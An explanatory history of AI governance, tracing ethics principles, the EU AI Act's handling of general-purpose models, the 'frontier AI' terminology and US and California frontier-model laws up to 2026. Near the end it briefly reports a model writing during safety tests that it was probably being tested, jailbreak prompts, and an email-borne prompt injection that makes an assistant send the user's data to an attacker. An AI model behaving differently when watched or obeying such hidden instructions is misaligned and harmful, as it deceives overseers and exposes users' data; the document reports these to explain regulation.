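# The history of global AI governance and how frontier AI came to be regulated

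## What AI governance is and who takes part in it

AI governance is the body of laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Dafoe (2022) gives the term two senses. The descriptive sense covers whatever actually steers the technology, while the normative sense is the aspiration that these arrangements lead to good decisions. Both senses include much more than government action, such as a company's decision to hold back a product or a custom among researchers of publishing test results.

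Since 2023, much of the effort has focused on frontier AI models, a small group of general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Lawmakers have not settled on a name for them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists "dual-use foundation models" in American federal documents and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in European law, and warns that these terms are not synonyms.

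Most of what governments have written about general-purpose AI is not legally binding. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed texts from twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. They found that only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law.

### The instruments

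Soft law means principles, codes and declarations that have no legal force. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted a well-known example in 2019, its Recommendation on AI. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, describe it as a political commitment by governments to make their best efforts. A government that ignores it suffers some damage to its reputation but no other penalty. Still, wording from soft law can end up in binding law. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

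A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that each of the three leading developers has since weakened or circumvented its own safety commitments, with no external standard to prevent it. The group is arguing for federal rules, but its legal point is sound, because outsiders usually have no way to enforce a company's promise unless a law gives it legal force.

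Technical standards are voluntary too, until a law refers to them. Experts, many of them from industry, draft them in standards bodies. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that meets a "harmonised standard", a term defined in *Article 3*, is legally presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained hundreds of action items, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Governing AI With Intelligence*. Such an order reaches companies only where Congress has already given an agency power over them, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

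A statute binds the people and firms within its scope and penalizes those who break it. California passed one for frontier models in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required documents, makes a prohibited false statement or departs from its own safety framework. A court can therefore enforce a company's own policy. The penalty is small for these companies, though, because a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, and one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that. An earlier version of the bill set the ceiling at $10 million.

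EU regulations are statutes in this sense, on a larger scale. Golpayegani and colleagues stress that they are unusual in international law because they bind private companies directly, without member states first having to pass their own laws.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it and generally affects companies through the laws those states then pass. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the same study, no signatory had ratified it as of March 2026.

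### The actors

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes the levers an actor holds from the ways other people can get the actor to use them. Many participants in this history have had no levers of their own and have worked entirely through influence.

Legislatures write the definitions, duties and penalties in AI laws, and they also negotiate some of them away. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both included a duty to bring in outside evaluators, but the final versions did not.

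The executive branch can block a legislature's bills or act without the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in September 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. On June 12, 2026, the federal government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by then.

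Regulators apply the rules and sometimes decide whom they cover. The European AI Office, part of the EU's executive, can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the usual size threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state requires developers to send summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to its Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the summaries confidential.

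Testing institutes are government bodies that examine advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by June 2026 had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But almost every evaluation body in the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied lacks the power to act on what it finds.

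Developers have the most direct control, because they choose what to train, how to test it and who gets access to it. They also know the most, and the public currently depends on large developers for much of what it learns about the dangers of new models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls this reliance disturbing but probably unavoidable for the foreseeable future. Some developers also draft policy. In 2025, Anthropic offered legislators its own transparency framework while they were debating the state bills.

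Researchers supply concepts and evidence, and they often take part in policymaking directly. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for California's bill SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the same code and co-wrote the report that California commissioned after its governor vetoed the bill.

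Campaign groups draft legislation and lobby. In California, a bill's official sponsors are outside organisations that put it forward together with a legislator. The campaign groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic supported and industry groups opposed. Philanthropists fund many such organisations. Open Philanthropy paid for the founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in 2019, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI policy*.

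CSIS argues that rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany resemble one another mainly because many of the same experts, companies and civil society groups, some with the same donors, worked on all of them between 2023 and 2025. If that is right, the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems that the governments reached the same conclusion independently. The overlap in participants would also help explain the absence of voices from the Global South, which CSIS mentions in passing.

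International bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the United Nations draft common texts and bring governments together, but they cannot compel a company to do anything. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### How developers make and release a model

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next fragment of text across writing that represents nearly the whole internet, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Its methods include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good answers. Running the finished model to answer a request is called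 inference.

A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, usually counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. The EU AI Act refers to this cumulative total. Policy papers often mistakenly define the unit as operations "per second", which measures a machine's speed.

Imposing duties at the training stage appealed to regulators because large-scale pretraining needs scarce chips and a lot of energy, which outsiders can track, and because the amount of computation roughly predicts the model's capabilities. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) credits this "pretraining paradigm" with making the industry relatively transparent and predictable. This advantage is shrinking as developers use more computation after pretraining. Early compute thresholds were based on the view that pretraining consumed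 roughly 99 percent of a model's training budget, but by mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent for post-training. Models had also begun to improve markedly when given more computation at inference, which a count of training operations does not include.

A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and give customers access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can then monitor for misuse, change the model or withdraw it. Alternatively, it can publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and fine-tune it again, perhaps to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. A developer may already be using the model internally before either kind of release.

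Laws impose duties at all of these points. The EU uses training compute to identify the most advanced models, puts light transparency duties on firms that fine-tune them, and requires providers of those models to report serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the later state bills revived that provision.

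European law also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, a general-purpose model is a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. According to European Commission guidance, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks with some independence) will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, so the rules for models and the rules for systems can both apply to it.

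### Regulating a use, a model or a company

A law can regulate how people use AI, the model itself, or the company that builds it. This choice determines who has to do the paperwork and which dangers the law can address.

Texas considered a use-based bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected a person's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. Supporters of use-based rules say they leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that these rules shift the burden to far more people. An employer who advertised a job on social media, for example, might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. This is the broadest reading of the bill, and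 a court might have interpreted it more narrowly. Their other objection is harder to answer. If a model learns to deceive people during training, its users have little chance of noticing, and rules for users come too late. Schwab and colleagues find the same delay in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, where prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

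SB 1047 would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute, and a later version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to file safety plans and take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Targeting models in this way leaves ordinary users alone, but training compute is only a proxy for danger and becomes less accurate over time. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes an earlier example from the 1990s, when American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed and officials had to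 revise the figure six times within a decade.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base regulation on the company than on individual models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The rules can then address problems that no test of a single model would reveal, such as careless handling of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an employee. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills do not change after they leave the factory.

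A spending test is designed to exempt small firms, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider an advantage. Whether it is one depends on how dangerous those firms' models are. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. A cheap but capable model from a small company would be exempt under a $1 billion spending threshold, just as it would be under a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

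Laws in force combine the approaches. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for uses and another for models. SB 53 identifies frontier models by compute and then assigns some duties by revenue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, but only those with revenue above $500 million must write and follow a full safety framework.

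The history divides into periods according to which of these targets governments took up. From 2016 to 2020, governments and companies mostly wrote principles. Rules for particular uses came in 2021 and 2022, with the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act and China's provisions on recommendation algorithms. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, governments turned to the models themselves, through Biden's executive order, the first AI Safety Summit in Britain and a hurried rewrite of the European bill. In 2024 and 2025, the EU, California and New York completed laws that placed the first binding duties on frontier developers. In June 2026, the US government began to intervene in model releases, through the export directive and an order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show it new models in advance.

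## From ethical principles to rules for particular uses, 2016 to 2022

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the first government reports on how to govern the technology. Most commenters consulted for the report thought broad regulation of AI would be a mistake at that stage. This view was reasonable, because an AI system of the time usually did one thing, such as recognising faces or ranking search results, and existing law often covered the activity already. Few officials also knew the technology well enough to write rules for it. Principles were much easier, since a company or a group of governments could agree on a page of them within months without settling what counted as AI or who would check compliance.

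Some companies also faced criticism. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon.

### The main declarations

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA research. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017), whose three founders all took part, described the 2017 conference as a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The participants produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. One of the longer-term principles was that AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively should be subject to strict safety and control measures. California's legislature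 endorsed the principles in 2018 in a non-binding resolution.

The first national AI strategies were mainly plans for industry and research. Canada's, announced in March 2017, put C$125 million into AI research and talent. China's, published that July, aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also included a 2025 deadline for a first set of AI laws and ethical norms. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022.

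In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people and asked it for ethics guidelines. The guidelines, published in April 2019, set out four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and turned them into seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum* to the Commission's later AI bill, the group revised its draft in response to more than 500 submissions, and over 350 organisations then tested a checklist based on the revised version.

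The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI a month later, with five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI and five recommendations for governments. Forty-two countries signed up immediately. In June 2019 the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the same text, which extended its reach to China and Russia.

The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had promoted, began work in June 2020 with fifteen founding members. It brought experts together on practical projects and had no power to make rules. The United States was the last G7 country to join. In November 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states supported its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which was more specific than most of its predecessors and opposed the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The United States, which had the most advanced AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and so took no part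 in the vote.

### How far the principles agreed

By 2019 there were enough of these documents to study as a group. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) carried out a scoping review, a broad search meant to map what a body of writing contains. They found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 percent of them released after 2016. They then grouped related words from the documents under eleven headings. Calls for "explainability" and "disclosure", for example, both counted towards transparency.

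| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in every document, but the first five appeared in more than half. Jobin and colleagues called this an emerging convergence, but warned that the documents differed in what they meant by each principle and how they proposed to act on it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits to improve transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. The broad headings also make the agreement look stronger than it was. "Non-maleficence", for example, covered everything from computer security to bodily harm.

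The guidelines also came from a narrow group. Private companies wrote 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from Britain, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The sample contains nothing from China, although the *Beijing AI Principles* came out in May 2019. *From What to How* (2019) compares those principles with the European and OECD texts and finds an emerging consensus, which it calls "fragile" because each set has gaps and uses slightly different terms.

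### The case against principles

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, noted that these lists resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. He argued that principles would have less influence in AI than they have had in medicine, because AI development lacks four things that make them work for doctors.

The first is a common aim, since doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and the law gives doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes its main duty to shareholders, and the people its product affects may never be its customers. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to specific rules. Software engineering has no licensing scheme or settled standard of care, and its professional associations' codes are short and theoretical.

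Third, medicine has proven methods for turning principles into decisions. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents to draw on. An AI developer told that a system must be "fair" has to work out what the word requires, and reasonable people disagree. A bank could approve loans for the same share of male and female applicants, or apply the same credit-score cut-off to both. Either policy could be called fair, but they will usually give different results. Finally, medicine has legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas a developer who ignores an ethics charter faces no comparable sanction.

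Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on abstract words hides political disagreements that reappear as soon as someone tries to apply those words. He also took seriously the complaint that industry-sponsored initiatives served to delay regulation, since a company's promise to behave well gives politicians a reason not to legislate.

Critics called this "ethics washing". One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was a member of the EU's expert group. He wrote in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members, many of them from industry, objected to the phrase "red lines", and the final guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

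It is hard to show that any particular declaration delayed a law. In Europe, a bill followed the principles within two years, and they helped to shape it. The Commission's *Memorandum* states that the legal requirements for high-risk AI were "derived from" the expert group's guidelines. The bill took human oversight, robustness and transparency from the guidelines, along with a ban on social scoring by public authorities, one of Metzinger's red lines.

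The OECD's definition of an AI system is a more exact test. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The Commission's 2021 draft used the same phrase but limited the definition to software built with techniques on an attached list. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states narrowed it again to systems that use machine learning or "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches. The final Act dropped the techniques and follows the OECD's revised wording of November 2023 almost exactly. The expert group's requirements are better evidence that principles affected what companies must do, because a definition only determines what a law covers.

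Principles had a smaller use inside companies. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) acknowledges that principles are vague and provide little accountability, but proposes that a company's own auditors use its declared principles as a standard for checking a model before release. This depends on the company letting them apply that standard.

Mittelstadt wrote that the principled approach to AI ethics could count as a success if it led to a regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users. The EU's law partly meets that test. It created enforceable duties, but they are more like a toy manufacturer's duty to make safe products than a doctor's duties to patients.

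### The European Commission's proposal of April 2021

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation when she became President of the European Commission in 2019. The Commission published a discussion paper in February 2020 and received 1,215 responses, most of which favoured some action. It then weighed several options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, because this would keep costs down and place the burden where harm was likely. The Commission's internal review board rejected the first impact assessment in December 2020 and accepted a revised one in March 2021. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April.

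The European Commission modelled its proposed AI Act on EU product-safety law, extending that law's procedure to software. Before a company sells a machine, a toy or a medical device in the EU, it must show that the product meets essential requirements, keep a technical file and attach the CE mark. Technical standards supply the detail, and national authorities can take unsafe products off the market.

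The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: a ban on a short list of practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation that causes harm. Police use of live facial recognition in public places also fell under the ban, with exceptions.
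- High risk: permission to sell, subject to conditions. This level covered safety components of regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring.
- Limited risk: a duty to inform people, for example that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal risk: no new duties.

Nearly all the obligations applied to high-risk systems. The provider, the company that put the system on the market under its own name, had to manage risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that a person could oversee it. The system also had to meet standards of accuracy and security. For most of the listed uses, the provider could assess its own compliance. It then had to register the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents.

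A system's risk level depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) compares an image-recognition system that looks for signs of skin cancer with one that looks for potholes in photographs of roads. The two may use much the same technique, but a regulator can judge the risk of each from its purpose.

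OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, had no such purpose. Customers used it for chatbots, advertising copy and hundreds of other products. Suppose a small French firm had built a program on GPT-3 to rank job applications. Recruitment was on the high-risk list, so the firm would have been the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to document how the system was developed and show that the training data were representative, complete and free of errors, but only OpenAI had those data. OpenAI would have had no high-risk duties, because its model had no listed purpose. The draft contained no article on models of this kind.

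### General-purpose systems in the Council

An EU bill needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. A different country chairs the Council every six months and writes the compromise texts. The texts from three of these countries each dealt with general-purpose AI differently.

Slovenia's proposal came first, and it left out the makers of general-purpose systems. In a progress report of 22 November 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) noted that such a maker may have little or no influence over whether a product built on its system complies with the law. Under Article 52a of the draft that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated a week later, selling or using a general-purpose system would not in itself trigger any requirement. Anyone who gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product that had one, became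 the provider and took on the duties. The article therefore left the French recruitment firm in the same position. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) pointed out that high-risk applications would still be covered.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, lobbied against the exclusion. It borrowed an argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, that the exclusion would put the burden on small European firms and spare the large American and Chinese developers. It also argued that one flaw in a widely used model could spread to every product built on it, and cited research showing anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. It wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse and to submit their systems to an outside assessor before release.

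France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, replaced the Slovenian article. The new version, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) of 13 May, covered any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose or as part of a high-risk product. The developer had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy, and give firms further down the supply chain the information they needed. Because these systems had no intended purpose, the developer was to read "intended purpose" in the requirements to mean "possible use" as a high-risk system.

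The text had two large gaps. A developer could avoid these duties by explicitly ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith and was invalid if the developer had sufficient reason to expect misuse, but a regulator would have had to prove that. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt altogether, however capable their models were. Developers also assessed their own compliance, although the Future of Life Institute had asked for an outside assessor.

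Industry objected anyway. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint statement by software and business associations, called the French text a "fundamental departure" from the law's original objective and a threat to AI development in Europe. The associations had a point about the departure, since the Commission had designed its requirements around a known use, and a developer cannot foresee every way a customer might use a language model. The Slovenian text had the opposite weakness, since it assigned the duties to firms that could not inspect the model.

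The Czech presidency postponed the choice. On 6 December 2022, ministers adopted a version that would apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only once the Commission had worked out how. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission would consult, assess the impact and consider what was technically feasible, and then adapt the requirements in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation over which the member states would have the final say. It would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do this.

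National ambassadors had approved that text on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament had not yet voted on its own version, and the final rules for these models were very different.

All three drafts treated a general-purpose system as a component that became risky through someone's use of it. None distinguished powerful models from weak ones. The French and Czech definitions covered any system meant for "generally applicable functions" such as translation or speech recognition, so a modest translation program and GPT-3 fell into the same category. The drafts also did not address whether a model could be dangerous in itself, for instance because it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

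### Early research on advanced AI

A small group of researchers was already asking that question. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018 by 26 authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI, examined how criminals and governments might use AI to attack computer systems, physical targets and political debate. It suggested that researchers consider assessing risks before they published and explore giving outsiders controlled access to a system instead of the system itself. Jobin and colleagues counted it as one of their 84 ethics guidelines, although it was more about security.

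Later that year Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He divided the subject into the technical landscape (what AI will be able to do, and when), the politics of AI among companies and states, and the institutions of an ideal governance system. Much of the agenda concerned systems far more capable than those of 2018 and the danger that competitors would neglect safety in a race to build them.

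OpenAI tried one of these ideas in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only the smallest of four versions, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model came out in November, after OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers dismissed the delay as publicity, and others complained that it kept them from studying the model. Withholding a model also does little to delay its spread if others can afford to copy it. In August, before the full release, two recent graduates of Brown University trained and released a comparable model using about $50,000 worth of computing.

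Almost none of this reached law before 2023. Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 stated that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, but created no duty for developers. The Future of Life Institute's campaign in Brussels was this community's most direct link to a bill. In its 2022 paper, the institute argued mainly from harms that had already occurred, such as biased output and leaked personal data, and did not mention the self-improving systems of the Asilomar principles. The American export control on advanced chips of October 2022 was the binding measure closest to the researchers' concerns, but the US government justified it mainly by China's military use of the chips.

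## How the frontier model became something to regulate, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, four months after the European Commission proposed its AI Act, Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" for the kind of model that fitted the proposal worst. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defined it as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and gave GPT-3 as an example. The researchers considered the term "general-purpose model", close to the one the EU later adopted, but thought it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it.

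They were concerned about emergence and homogenisation in these models. Emergence was the appearance of abilities nobody had designed. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, against 1.5 billion for GPT-2, and could take on a new task from a written description alone. Its developers had neither trained it to do this nor anticipated it. Homogenisation was a concern because almost all the best language systems were by then adaptations of a few models, so a flaw in one could spread to many systems. The Future of Life Institute was soon making this argument in Brussels.

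The term "foundation model" did not imply that a model was powerful or dangerous. It also covered BERT, a 2018 Google model that helped rank search results. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledged that the social effects of a specific product are easier to judge than those of a model that could be used in many products. EU governments faced the same difficulty that autumn.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

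OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within two months. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review might at some point be important before training future systems, and the signatories said that point had come. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

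No leading developer announced a pause, and it was unclear which systems the letter covered. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". Anyone drafting a law on the same models would have to define them more clearly.

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, also called for licences that year.

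Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that proposed no rules but said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day that the greatest risks came from the people who control the technology. They also noted that the British prime minister's office and a White House strategy document had already addressed extinction. In July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies.

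### "Frontier AI" and the other terms

That month 24 researchers and lawyers published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that specified more clearly what governments could regulate (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out destructive cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition says "could" so that some duties would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

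They conceded that the definition was too vague for a statute, and some of them preferred one that covered any attempt to develop new and broad capabilities. The British government chose a definition closer to the second for its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where "frontier AI" meant general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. That is now the usual sense, so a company can have a frontier model that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

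Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued in October, used a fourth term, "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights and work in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so.

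Suppose one developer trains a model only on virus genomes, and it predicts which mutations would make a virus deadlier. Another developer releases a chatbot that can discuss any topic but can answer only elementary-school questions about biology. The four terms apply to these two models as follows.

| Term | Virus model | Simple chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | No, its data and uses are too narrow | Yes |
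| General-purpose AI | No, it does one kind of task | Yes, if it does many kinds of task competently |
| Frontier AI (2023 white paper) | No, the authors left out narrow models | No, it is too weak |
| Dual-use foundation model | No, it is not trained on broad data | No, it does nothing dangerous well |

The virus model falls outside all four terms, although it is the more dangerous of the two. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left out narrow models, reasoning that someone who builds a tool for designing pathogens knows what it is for, so a targeted law can deal with that person more easily. But some of their best evidence of danger came from a narrow model. When researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Biden's order partly closed this gap with a separate reporting rule that set a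 much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in 2024 that people should stop saying "frontier AI" because the word recalls colonial settlement and presents the technology as territory for the first arrivals to claim. Defenders can answer that they need some word for the most advanced models, and that this one has a practical meaning apart from its history. California still put "frontier" in the title of its 2025 statute, and the US order of June 2026 applies to "covered frontier models". The Institute for Law & AI also warns that courts often read an undefined term in its ordinary sense, which may not be what specialists mean by it.

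### Why regulate before release

Most AI rules under discussion in 2023 applied to particular uses, such as policing or hiring. Anderljung and colleagues argued that such rules would miss some of the most severe risks, and gave three reasons for placing duties on the developer before release.

Their first premise was that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but its performance on particular tasks, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had sometimes jumped. Nobody can test a model on every possible task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For instance, they discovered that a model often solved harder problems when told to reason step by step.

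Some of the jumps may have come from how researchers scored the tests, as Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023. If a test requires a five-digit answer and gives no partial credit, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90 percent, its score rises to 59 percent. Steady improvement in a skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. This makes capabilities look more predictable, provided that someone measures the right skill in advance. Regulators still have to worry about the whole task, though, since a weapon may fail if one step in making it is wrong.

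A more damaging objection in 2023 was that there was little evidence of danger. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the models then in use did not appear to have the kind of dangerous capabilities they described, so their case rested on a forecast. By 2025 the developers' own assessments had changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had demonstrated that its model could do this, and both were judging their own products. In June 2026 the US government created the category of covered frontier models because of cyber capabilities, which suggests that officials no longer regarded the danger as hypothetical.

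Testing also became harder to rely on. Anderljung and colleagues had warned that a model might behave differently when tested. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes written during safety tests that it was probably being tested.

The second premise was that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Users had found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In a related attack, someone hides instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant to send the user's data to the attacker. Developers often cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one, since a propagandist and an advertising agency may ask for the same paragraph.

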